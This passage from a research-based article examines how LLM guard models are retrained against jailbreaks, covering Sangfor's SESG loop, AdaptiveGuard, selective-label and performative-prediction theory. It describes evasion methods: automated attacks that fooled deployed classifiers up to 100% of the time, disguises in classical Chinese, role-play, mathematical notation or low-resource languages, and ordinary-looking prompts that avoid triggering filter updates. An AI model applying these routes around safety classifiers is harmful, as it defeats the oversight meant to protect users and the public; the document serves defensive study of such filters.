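Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the attacks got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Some elaborate disguises succeeded 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, a trade-off that a limit would produce. The strongest attack, an automated search, succeeded 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Among the prompts it generated, those with better scores from the classifier did not lead to worse answers. The researchers suspect that the attack misleads the classifier without altering the question. In the illustration's terms, the attack's limit is larger than m.

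Results may differ for longer tasks. In a preliminary test that required the model to act over many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even with a version of Opus 4.6 that had not been trained to refuse. Disguising prompts may therefore limit some kinds of misuse more than others.

The limit also depends on what the filter's weights measure. Zhu and Han justify a linear filter by citing work in which harmful and harmless prompts are almost linearly separable. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with support vector machines trained on the internal states of language models. Accuracy was above 98% on data like the training data but fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts.

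Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts with something innocent but kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged most of these prompts. When the researchers reworded the innocent prompts without changing what they asked for, the classifiers correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them. Attackers can reword harmful requests just as freely, so a filter that relies on phrasing leaves them many ways to evade it.

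Developers might create a limit by choosing a signal that attackers can't change without defeating their own purpose. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes a filter called LADE that reads the probabilities the main model assigns to the first token, or word fragment, of its answer. An attacker has to change those probabilities and still get a harmful answer from the same model. With a separate guard model, the attacker can pursue the two goals more independently. In one test, an automated attack used 50 harmful prompts against each filter in turn, with the same budget. LADE recognized 24 of the prompts, one separate guard model recognized 11, and the others recognized at most 1.

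## Sangfor's guard model, retrained on live customer traffic

Since April 2026, the Chinese security company Sangfor Technologies has updated its guard model mainly through an automated system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails). Ming and colleagues follow the model from v0, deployed on March 30, 2026, through six updates to v6. Unlike the simulations so far, this loop ran on real customer traffic. The model learned each of six new threats within about a day of the threat being confirmed. Ming and colleagues did not track how attackers responded to the updates, so it remains unknown whether the loop is settling.

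### From a missed threat to a new version

Two kinds of failure can start an update. Either a new jailbreak technique disguises a familiar harmful request, or people ask in ordinary words for a kind of harm the training data did not cover.

Sangfor's security team collects new techniques from customer reports, its own attack exercises, recent papers and security forums. It learns of new kinds of harm mostly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling. SESG also searches the traffic for unfamiliar topics. It computes an embedding of each conversation and averages its distance to the 10 nearest training examples. If this average is higher than for 99% of the training examples, SESG keeps the conversation and groups it with similar ones. Groups of at least 30 go to the security team, which decides whether they show a new harm, a harmless change in what people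 ask about, or noise. The team must confirm each update before it starts, which also makes it harder for attackers to plant training data.

The team then writes a description of the threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Several language models use these to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new technique, SESG works out rewriting rules and applies them to plain requests from a pool of over 100,000. It rewrites both harmful and harmless requests so that the filter does not learn to block the style itself. For a new kind of harm, the harmless examples cover the same topic as the harmful ones. For instance, requests for betting advice appear alongside requests for material that discourages gambling.

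After checking the labels, SESG uses the deployed filter to decide which examples to keep. It runs each example through the filter eight times and counts it as hard if the filter gets it wrong at least once or if the filter's average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps all the hard examples and only some of the easy ones.

In each round, Sangfor starts again from the same base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and trains it on the data kept from every round so far. One passage in the paper describes training as starting from the deployed filter, but the detailed description does not. If an update goes badly, Sangfor can discard it and nothing carries over to the next.

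The release rules depend on the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts the filter catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. A perfect filter scores 100.

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 90 on the new threat | Generate new training data |
| At least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
| Anything else | Add a stage of reinforcement learning and test again |

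The extra stage penalizes missed harmful prompts more heavily than wrongful blocks. If a threat fails a second time, people take over.

### Six threats, before and after

The table shows F1 scores on the six threats in the order in which SESG dealt with them.

| Threat | v0 | Last version before its update | First version trained on it | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
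| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each update raised the score on the threat it targeted above 95, and later updates barely lowered it. Training on one threat helped only a little with the others. The first five updates together raised the score on mathematical notation by about 11 points, and the sixth, which targeted it, added 28. Ming and colleagues repeated the sequence with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and saw the same pattern. Even the largest scored only 20.3 on territorial claims before training on them, so a bigger filter would not have fixed this weakness.

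The "before" score of 84.1 for v0 on the role-play test set is poor. The set contains 1,260 harmful prompts and 643 harmless ones, so a filter that blocked everything would score 79.7, and v0 blocked two-thirds of the harmless prompts. The test sets also include prompts that the deployed filter had got wrong, which makes older versions look worse than they would on a random sample of traffic.

Three other test sets avoid this selection because they reproduce published attacks instead of using Sangfor's traffic. They contain only harmful prompts, so they can't be used to measure wrongful blocks, but the share of attacks caught can be calculated from F1. By this illustrative calculation, the share caught rose from 60% to 89% for attacks in classical Chinese, from 70% to 94% for those using role-play, and from 56% to 86% for those using formal logic. The improvement is real, but smaller than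 the scores on Sangfor's own test sets suggest.

Scores on six general safety benchmarks hardly changed between v0 and v6. Five rose by at most 3 points, and the sixth fell by 0.2.

An update takes about 16 hours: 2 for the security team to confirm the threat and prepare examples, 5 to generate data, 3 to check and select it, and 6 to train. The reinforcement learning stage, which two of the six updates needed, brings the total to 24. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand. These figures exclude the review before release and the time before anyone notices a threat, when attackers can use it freely.

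Between April and June 2026, 15 threats needed an update, and SESG handled 14 of them. At its earlier pace of three or four a month, the team would have handled six to eight. SESG failed twice on the remaining threat, an attack in a language with little text available for training, because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages. The team then took over. Attackers who discovered this weakness would have good reason to switch to those languages.

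### Errors that lean one way

On an unfamiliar threat, the filter tends to make mostly one kind of mistake. The first version missed more than half of the harmful gambling prompts, while on role-play it caught nearly all the harmful prompts but blocked most of the harmless ones too. The hard examples therefore mostly have the same label, and a filter trained on them alone may start making the opposite mistake. To counter this, SESG adds half as many easy examples as there are hard ones for the label the filter handles better, and a quarter as many for the other label.

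Ming and colleagues tested this choice on two threats, varying only which of the 4,000 new examples they kept.

| Examples kept | Gambling: harmful caught | Gambling: harmless blocked | Role-play: harmful caught | Role-play: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (v0) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Hard only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard and easy, with the two rates swapped | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
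| Hard and easy, as in SESG | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |

The hard-only filter for role-play overshoots. It stops blocking most harmless prompts but misses about 11% of the harmful ones, compared with 3% for v0. In a one-number loop, this would be negative feedback. It would arise even if attackers never changed their prompts, because the deployed filter's mistakes determine the next training set.

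In the gambling case, for example, the sizes of the training sets imply roughly 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. Adding SESG's easy examples brings the totals to about 1,900 and 840, or 2.3 to 1. This small change in the ratio probably can't by itself explain why wrongful blocks fell from 8.8% to 1.5%. The easy harmless examples may also have helped by showing the filter cases it already handled correctly.

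SESG's selection does about as well as keeping everything. On gambling it catches about seven more harmful prompts out of 357, and on role-play the two are practically equal. The main benefit is a smaller training set, with 2,740 new examples for gambling and 2,235 for role-play. This saving adds up when every later update retrains on the same data.

### What the scores leave open

A filter could keep all six scores high while its loop was settling, drifting or alternating. For example, the classical Chinese test prompts stayed the same after v1 came out, so v6's score of 96.2 on them doesn't show whether the people behind those prompts gave up, improved the disguise or moved to another technique.

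The scores are evidence against the kind of alternation seen in the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, where each new filter stopped catching a trick once spammers dropped it, and the spammers then brought it back. SESG keeps the training data for every past threat, and its score on classical Chinese never fell below 95.2 in later versions. It should therefore still block that technique if attackers return to it unchanged.

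Ming and colleagues also did not measure whether the updates became smaller. Sangfor could check by running successive versions on the same sample of everyday traffic and counting the prompts on which they disagree. Two filters trained separately on identical data would also disagree on some prompts, so if the filter were converging, the count would fall towards that level rather than zero. A falling count would be evidence of convergence, but only on the kinds of prompt in the sample.

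The theory also fits SESG only loosely, because user traffic influences the filter's training indirectly, through examples that language models write to match the team's description of a threat.

Uber's filter for its customer-facing AI agents has a similarly indirect feedback loop. It checks requests against written lists of what an agent should and should not handle, and Uber revises those lists as traffic changes (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, *Persona Guardrail*, 2026). After an agent launches, the filter first runs in "shadow mode", observing traffic without blocking anything. Pal and colleagues use this period to find legitimate requests that the lists omit. It could also provide a baseline for measuring how users respond to the filter, since the filter has not yet blocked any of their requests.

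### Threats that arrive from outside

Some of Sangfor's threats came from papers and forums, and their inventors may never have encountered its filter. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how much such outside changes can matter. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, and used archived votes from a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate which jailbreaks were popular each day. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The jailbreak writers could not have been responding to this detector, because it did not exist yet, but many were presumably responding to changes in the chatbots.

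Weekly retraining on all the data so far almost eliminated the problem. With 0.1% of harmless prompts wrongly blocked, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, against 95.8% for the fixed one. After the first month, it was trained on its own predictions instead of human labels. Piet and colleagues attribute this success to popular jailbreaks changing slowly. But on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers. Leaving out easy examples hurt here too. When the researchers retrained the detector only on the half of the data it was least sure about, it did slightly worse than the fixed one.

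Real traffic mixes outside shift with responses to the filter. *Partially Performative Prediction* represents the traffic in round t as

(1 − s) × D(θ) + s × P_t

where s is the share of traffic that comes from outside and P_t is what that share looks like in round t. Only the remaining share, 1 − s, responds to the filter, so the sensitivity of the whole falls from ε to (1 − s)ε. Each round then has its own stable filter, and one retraining brings the deployed filter closer to it:

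distance after retraining ≤ (1 − s)ρ × distance before

Traffic that the filter doesn't affect therefore makes the retraining loop more stable. If it makes up 60% of the total, the convergence guarantee holds for any ρ below 2.5 instead of 1. But the stable filter changes whenever this outside traffic changes, so retraining has to keep adjusting to reach it.

As an illustration, let ρ be 1 and s be one half, so that each retraining at least halves the distance. If the stable filter then moves by 1 every round, a filter that starts exactly on target can fall behind by 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on toward 2. In general, with a factor k and a move of m per round, the lag can approach

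m/(1 − k)

Even if nobody responds to the filter and k is 0, the filter always lags one round behind because it was trained on the previous round's traffic.

Whether the lag gets that large depends on the sign of the feedback. If the target keeps moving in one direction, the lag approaches 2 with b = 0.5 but only 0.67 with b = −0.5, because negative feedback makes each retraining overshoot in the direction the target moves next. If the target moves back and forth instead, as it might if two jailbreak techniques alternated in popularity, the overshoot is in the wrong direction and the lag with b = −0.5 approaches 2.

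Strong feedback hurts twice, because it also makes the stable filter more sensitive to outside changes. When s stays constant, *Partially Performative Prediction* shows that one move is at most

(β/γ) × s × (change in the outside traffic)/(1 − k)

Substituting this for m puts a second factor of 1 − k in the denominator, so raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 would multiply the limit on the lag by 25 for the same outside change.

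The paper tests these effects in a simulation based on data from 30,000 credit card customers, in which some customers adjust their features to improve their scores. A larger outside share increased the scorer's excess loss compared with the stable scorers when the outside group changed at random every round, but reduced it when the group stayed the same.

For jailbreaks, the two groups will often be hard to separate. A technique may first appear for reasons unrelated to Sangfor's filter, but once the filter blocks it, the people using that technique have a reason to adapt. This makes the outside share s hard to define, let alone measure.

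### How much old data can steady the loop

SESG trains on data from all earlier rounds, and pooling data this way can help retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* studies retraining on a weighted mix of past datasets, each gathered under a different version of the model. Mixing doesn't change which models are stable, because once a model stops changing, the mix eventually consists of data gathered under that model.

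The main theorem concerns the average of the last two datasets. It builds on the neural network framework of Mofakhami and colleagues, where √ε × M/γ, rather than ρ, must stay below a threshold. Averaging raises that threshold from 1 to 2/√3, or about 1.155. The paper also proves a limit on pooling under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues. For some problems, no mix of past datasets can shrink the error faster than by a factor of ρ/2 per round in the long run. Ordinary retraining shrinks it by a factor of ρ, so pooling can at best halve that factor.

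In the one-number loop, the benefit depends on the sign of the feedback. Take the earlier example in which b is −1 and the share of borderline prompts blocked alternates between 10% and 30%. If the operator retrains on the average of the last two datasets, the illustration becomes

10, 30, 20, 15, 22.5, 21.25, 18.1 …

and settles at 20. Averaging steadies the loop for any negative b above −2. Positive feedback is different. At b = 1.1 the filter still moves away from the stable value, by about 7% more each round, until it reaches the end of its range. Keeping old data can thus stop a filter from swinging back and forth, but not from growing ever stricter because reviewers take its blocks as evidence of harm.

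In a simulation with credit applicants, training on two datasets instead of one nearly halved the early changes in loss that each deployment caused. Adding more datasets reduced these changes further, but each addition helped less and increased the computation needed for training.

Unlike these methods, SESG stores synthetic examples of particular threats rather than samples of the traffic each version of the filter received, so the theorems don't cover it. Its pool of examples protects against forgetting but contains little information about how people responded to a stricter or looser filter.

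### Testing whether the filter causes the drift

*Partially Performative Prediction* has no method for telling from a log whether the filter or something outside it caused a change in traffic. The cause matters to an operator because retraining only has to be fast enough to keep up with outside shift, whereas *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that retraining against drift the filter caused may provoke more of it.

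*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) proposes an experiment that divides a feature's range into bands and gives every case in a band the same prediction, regardless of what the model would predict. Neighboring bands get opposite predictions. The experiment swaps all the predictions at regular intervals, so they look like a checkerboard when plotted by band over time.

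If predictions influence the traffic, the number of cases in a band should rise or fall in step with the swaps. Shifts with outside causes would not be expected to follow that schedule. The method measures the change from the start to the end of each period, separately for correct and incorrect predictions, then tests statistically whether the two sets of changes differ.

The researchers tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, in which correct predictions made similar cases more common. It detected strong effects reliably, and longer periods between swaps helped it detect weaker ones. When there was no effect, it raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but the upper end is far above the 1% expected from a single test at their significance level. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps.

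They also tried two standard drift detectors. ADWIN, which monitors the features, often detected the drift better than the checkerboard did, but it can't identify the cause. DDM, which monitors the error rate, detected nothing, because this kind of feedback doesn't necessarily increase the model's errors. An operator who monitors only a filter's accuracy could therefore miss self-caused drift.

The method would be hard to apply to guard models. It failed completely on a dataset of credit card transactions in which only 0.172% belonged to the rarer class, and jailbreaks may be just as rare. It also works poorly once a deployed model has pushed the traffic into a stable state, because no change is left to detect. Most seriously, the checkerboard deliberately gives wrong predictions, so a guard model would have to let some harmful prompts through.

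A smaller experiment might confine the random decisions to borderline prompts, where either decision is defensible. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many cases a related test needs. It assigns predictions at random and compares the outcomes in the two groups. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of each group with a given outcome, the required number per group, at a 5% significance level, is about

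N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

Suppose 2% of users whose borderline prompt was blocked later send a disguised harmful prompt, compared with 1% of those whose prompt was allowed. The formula gives about 1,140 users per group. If the shares are 0.2% and 0.1%, it gives about 11,500. At these sizes the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An operator should therefore plan for several times as many users. Gower-Winter and Krempl also find that when the two shares are nearly equal, even 10,000 cases per group can be too few.

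The operator could also give random halves of its users two different versions of the filter, both of which it considers safe to release, and compare what each half types over the following weeks. This would underestimate how much the filter changes what users type if attackers in one half shared what they learned with those in the other, as they do on jailbreak forums.

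## AdaptiveGuard, which chooses the prompts it learns from

SESG retrains its filter only after Sangfor's security team confirms a threat, whereas the filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) starts its own updates. A detector flags prompts that look unlike the training data, and the filter learns only from those. The researchers developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company that had replaced its menu-based customer assistant with one built on a language model.

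### How the detector works

The filter is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 short prompts labeled safe or unsafe. For each prompt x it produces two raw scores, z_safe and z_unsafe, which an energy score combines:

energy(x) = −T × log(e^(z_safe/T) + e^(z_unsafe/T))

T is a constant. The energy is low if the filter gives either label a high raw score. With T = 1, raw scores of 5 and −5 give an energy of −5, while two zeros give −0.69. During training, the loss adds a penalty when an ordinary prompt has high energy or a sample jailbreak has low energy, so the filter learns to represent the two differently.

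Once the filter is in use, the detector relies on another measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which did better than the energy score in the researchers' tests. It starts from f(x), a list of numbers that GPT-2 computes for the prompt in its second-to-last layer, and compares it with the average for each class c of training prompts, safe and unsafe:

distance to class c = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

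Here μ_c is the class average, and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction. A difference counts for more in directions where the training prompts vary little. The detector flags a prompt if its distance to the nearer class average is larger than that of 99% of the training prompts.

A flagged prompt triggers an update by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Each update takes about 0.6 seconds.

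To test this, Yang and colleagues rewrote 1,050 harmful prompts using ten known jailbreak techniques and mixed them with 954 prompts in plain language. The detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. For each technique, the filter trained on about 50 flagged prompts, one at a time, while the researchers measured how many of 50 others it caught. The filter's catch rate peaked after a median of 2 updates, and 38 in the slowest case. LlamaGuard, a larger and widely used guard model, needed a median of 4. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on plain-language prompts stayed near 85 throughout.

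In another test, a single filter learned all ten techniques in turn and caught every test prompt. But the researchers tested the filter on each technique after that technique's own updates, so the result doesn't show whether it still recognized the first technique after learning the tenth.

### Where the labels come from

Every prompt used for an update was a known jailbreak, so "unsafe" was always the right label. Live traffic would be harder to label because the detector doesn't flag only jailbreaks. The reported figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the plain-language prompts. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are jailbreaks. The detector would flag about 96 of them, along with some 340 ordinary prompts. If the system labeled every flagged prompt unsafe, nearly four-fifths of its updates would come from ordinary prompts, many of them harmless. Someone would have to sort the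 flagged prompts first, and the paper doesn't describe that step.

The updates also contained no harmless prompts in an unusual form. For example, one of the ten techniques translates a request into Zulu. A filter that learned to block everything in Zulu would catch all of those test prompts, and the plain-language test would not reveal the problem. SESG avoids this by rewriting harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones.

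Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on the six threats that SESG had handled. The table gives F1 scores.

| Threat | Did the detector flag any prompts? | AdaptiveGuard | SESG (v6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about territory | no | 18.80 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | no | 70.05 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | yes | 86.35 | 98.20 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | yes | 92.52 | 97.00 |
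| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | yes | 93.59 | 96.24 |
| Role-play | yes | 94.49 | 97.87 |

The first two threats consist of ordinary-looking sentences, and the detector flagged none of them, so AdaptiveGuard did not update. For the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples, but Ming and colleagues let AdaptiveGuard train on all the examples, which probably raised its scores. The detector did flag gambling prompts, which were also in ordinary words, so it can notice some new topics.

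An adaptive attacker has an incentive to write prompts that look ordinary, since these can pass the filter without triggering an update. The filter then stays the same from one round to the next because it has received no data about its failures. An operator could mistake this stability for convergence.

### Errors that leave no label

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that lenders and employers likewise don't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan or done the job well.

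A guard model's mistakes can go unnoticed whether it blocks or allows a prompt. If it blocks a prompt, the main model gives no answer, so nobody can judge whether the answer would have been harmful. If it allows a harmful prompt, the main model answers, but possibly no one at the company ever reads the answer. The operator has one advantage over a judge or a lender, because a blocked prompt stays in the log, and a reviewer can read it later or run it through the main model in private.

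The missing labels distort evaluation as well as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core problem as having to evaluate a new system with data gathered under the one it is meant to improve on. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 harmful prompts and blocks 600. Reviewers confirm all 600, and outside reports reveal 20 of the 400 that got through. In the log, the filter appears to have caught 600 of 620 harmful prompts, or 97%, but it actually caught 60%. If the operator counts unreported prompts as harmless, the next version will also train on 380 mislabeled harmful prompts.

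Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the labeled cases that resemble the unlabeled ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even if the data include everything the decision-maker knew. When past decisions left every case of some kind unlabeled, the data contain no similar labeled cases to give more weight to.

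Learning theorists call a related problem apple tasting, because you have to bite an apple to find out whether it is good. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner sees the true label only when it predicts 1. If 1 means "block", this matches an operator whose reviewers read only blocked prompts. If the labels came from judging the main model's answers instead, only allowed prompts would have labels, and the operator would not find out which blocks were wrong.

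*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) describes a remedy by Helmbold and colleagues, who first studied apple tasting. The learner randomly changes some of its 0 predictions to 1s, less and less often over time. A lender who did this would have to make risky loans, but a guard model's operator can get the same information without blocking anyone, by sending a random sample of allowed prompts to reviewers. Against jailbreakers, the sampling shouldn't taper off, because they keep inventing new disguises.

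Random review finds rare failures slowly. If 100 of a million allowed prompts are harmful, a random sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. Reviewing borderline prompts more often would direct reviewers away from the most successful attacks, because well-disguised attacks get low harm scores.

*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also chooses which case to look at next from a fixed set. It calls a problem learnable if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of cases. AdaptiveGuard chooses which prompts to learn from, but it has much less control than this learner because attackers decide which prompts arrive.

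### Filters that label their own data

Using the filter's own predictions to fill in missing labels takes the least effort. In Piet and colleagues' study of 2023 jailbreaks, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on human labels for every prompt.

That detector had started with a month of human labels, and it performed worse when Piet and colleagues gave it only a week of them. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught with 0.3% of harmless prompts wrongly blocked.

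| Retraining | Human labels | Its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The detector gained nothing from retraining on its own labels every two months. A simpler detector, with only its last layer trainable, got slightly worse when it learned from its own labels, even after starting with a month of human labels. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't write prompts to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker would look for prompts that the current version mislabels, and self-labeling would pass those mistakes on to the next version.

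Piet and colleagues suggest a separate check based on a prompt's effects. If the main model's answer is harmful, the system removes the harmful request from the prompt, inserts ten other harmful requests in turn, and tests whether the remaining text still gets harmful answers. On two automated attacks that the self-trained detector mostly missed, this check caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that drew harmful answers. But it tests for reusable jailbreak text, so it would probably miss a plainly worded false claim about territory, as AdaptiveGuard did.

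Adding some human labels should gradually correct the filter's mistakes. Hardt analyzes language models that train partly on their own output, and the same calculation applies to a filter that predicts the probability of harm. If people supply a share h of each round's labels and the filter supplies the rest, each retraining multiplies the distance between the filter's predictions and the true probabilities by 1 − h. With h = 5%, that distance halves in about 14 rounds.

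This assumes the operator discards old data. If it keeps everything, each new batch of human labels is a smaller part of a growing pool, and the old mistakes stay in the pool. Hardt shows that the distance after t rounds is then proportional to t^(−h). With h = 5%, halving the distance would take roughly a million rounds.

### A sample that agrees with the filter

Even correct labels can mislead if the people in the sample respond to predictions differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a route-planning app tested in San Francisco before its release to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users behave as the app predicts, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. Retraining on the test users' data then makes the app look better and better while it becomes less useful to the other drivers.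 Rodemann and colleagues call this an empirical echo chamber.

Something similar could happen if an operator tested a guard model on a few business customers. The customers' employees might stop sending the kinds of prompts it blocks, which would make it look accurate. Jailbreakers among the general public would instead disguise their prompts.

Rodemann and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how much worse a model could do outside its sample. They illustrate it with records of 60,147 Germans who had lost their jobs, treating any change in a person's record over the first 14 days as a response to the model. Only 3% of the records changed, but the average loss in the whole population could still exceed the loss in the sample by up to 0.30. The response accounted for 0.29 of this and the limited sample size for 0.01. For comparison, a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69.

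The limit covers the worst case and may be far above the real gap. It grows with the share of people who respond, so a model that changes more people's behavior has weaker guarantees about anyone outside the sample. It can also grow with each retraining, so the first model, trained before anyone responded, has the tightest guarantee. The later samples are still useful for estimating what share of the population will respond. This estimate would be unreliable for jailbreakers, because the theory assumes the original sample was drawn at random from the population.

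### What retraining can recover

Hardt is more optimistic about labels that the filter has influenced. Suppose that the average label for a prompt x is

a × signal(x) + b × filter(x)

Here signal(x) is how harmful the prompt really is, from −1 for clearly harmless to +1 for clearly harmful, and filter(x) is the score from the current filter. The weight a is above zero, and b is the feedback strength. With squared error and a penalty of δ times the squared score, each prompt's next score is again its average label divided by 1 + δ:

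next filter(x) = [a × signal(x) + b × filter(x)]/(1 + δ)

Retraining settles if b is strictly between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the filter it settles on is

a/(1 + δ − b) × signal(x)

For example, suppose a = 0.2 and the filter starts by scoring every prompt 0. The table shows how the score of a clearly harmful prompt changes. A clearly harmless prompt always has the opposite score.

| b | δ | Score in successive versions | Outcome |
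|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0, 0.20, 0.34, 0.44 … | settles at 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 … | drifts |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0, 0.20, −0.04, 0.25, −0.10 … | growing swings |
| −1.2 | 0.5 | 0, 0.13, 0.03, 0.11 … | settles at 0.07 |

In the first row, the filter influences the labels much more than the true signal does, yet it eventually ranks prompts only by how harmful they are. Each retraining adds the same signal, while the influence of the starting filter fades. In the third row, every second version after the first has a negative score, so it rates harmful prompts as safer than harmless ones. The penalty in the last row stops these swings and keeps the ranking correct.

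The penalty also shrinks the scores. A cutoff of 0.5 would block clearly harmful prompts in the first row but nothing in the last, so the operator has to lower the cutoff. Lowering it could undo the benefit of the penalty, because people respond to what the filter blocks and usually can't see its scores.

Suppose the average label is 0.2 × signal − 0.5 × decision, where the decision is +1 for a block and −1 otherwise, and the filter blocks every prompt with a score above 0. While the filter blocks a clearly harmful kind of prompt, with a signal of 1, its average label is −0.3, so the next version allows it. The average label then rises to 0.7, so the following version blocks it again. No penalty can stop this cycle, because dividing a score by 1 + δ never changes its sign.

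Positive feedback is easier to handle. Hardt proves that if the operator rescales the scores to the same overall size after each retraining, the filter converges to the right ranking however strong the feedback is, unless the filter starts out exactly backwards. Rescaling would also fix the ranking in the drifting case, where b is 1.

The ranking is only guaranteed to hold if b is the same for all prompts. Hardt also considers feedback that varies between prompts, in which case the penalty can put them in the wrong order. Suppose that reviewers tend to trust the filter on borderline prompts, which have a signal of 0.5 and b = 0.7, while attackers work against it on clearly harmful prompts, which have b = −1.2. With a = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the borderline prompts settle at a score of 0.125 and the clearly harmful ones at 0.074. Any cutoff that blocks the clearly harmful prompts then blocks the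 borderline ones too.

### Estimating the feedback from successive updates

In a loop with one number and no penalty, b is the second change divided by the first. For a filter that scores many prompts, the operator can run three successive versions on the same sample and average over it, using Hardt's formula:

b = (1 + δ) × average of (first change × second change) / average of (first change)²

In the last row of the table, the changes for a clearly harmful prompt are 0.133 and −0.107. Their ratio is −0.8, and multiplying by 1.5 gives the correct b of −1.2. The operator can also work out a × signal from the same three versions, and then calculate the stable filter without waiting for retraining to converge. But if b is −1.2 and there is no penalty, later retraining would magnify any small error in that filter.

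The error from an outside shift can be large. Suppose b is 0.7, but a new jailbreak technique raises a × signal from 0.2 to 0.3 between the first and second retraining. The scores go from 0 to 0.20 to 0.44, which gives an estimate of 1.2 for b. The operator would conclude that the filter was diverging when it was converging.

Randomness in training also introduces error into the estimate of b. If three versions differed only by independent random noise of equal size, the formula without a penalty would give about −0.5, because an unusually high score in the middle version makes the first change too large and the second too small. An operator should therefore train several copies of each version and average their scores before estimating b.

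### Prompts that drop out of the data

Hardt's formula gives each kind of prompt its own best score, so it doesn't matter if the filter changes how common each kind is. But the formula, like Mofakhami and colleagues' theorem for neural networks, applies only if no kind disappears completely or appears for the first time, so it doesn't cover jailbreakers who drop a blocked technique and invent another.

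The prompts also need labels that carry some of the true signal. If a kind of prompt arrives without labels, as the false claims about territory did with AdaptiveGuard, the training loss doesn't determine its score, so the filter has to generalize from other prompts. If the filter supplies the labels itself, a is 0 and b is 1, so the score never changes in Hardt's model. The self-trained detector in Piet and colleagues' study did improve, presumably because it could generalize from prompts it had labeled correctly to slightly different ones. Hardt's model doesn't include this kind of generalization.

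*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires two similar conditions to evaluate decision rules precisely. Every kind of case must have a real chance of being labeled, and among cases with the same recorded features, the chance of being labeled can't depend on the true outcome. User reports about a guard model probably fail the second condition, since people are more likely to report an answer that caused obvious harm.

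Very rare prompts are a problem even if they never disappear. Hardt also studies a filter that updates after every prompt. With a fixed step size, the upper bound on its long-run squared error is inversely proportional to κ, a lower bound on how much the prompts vary in every direction the filter measures. If blocking a technique made its distinctive features so rare that κ fell to a tenth of its previous value, the upper bound on the error would be ten times as high.

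The operator can keep abandoned techniques in the training data by storing labeled examples of them, as SESG does. But the operator has no examples of a new technique to store until someone notices it.

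## SpamBayes and attackers who write the training data

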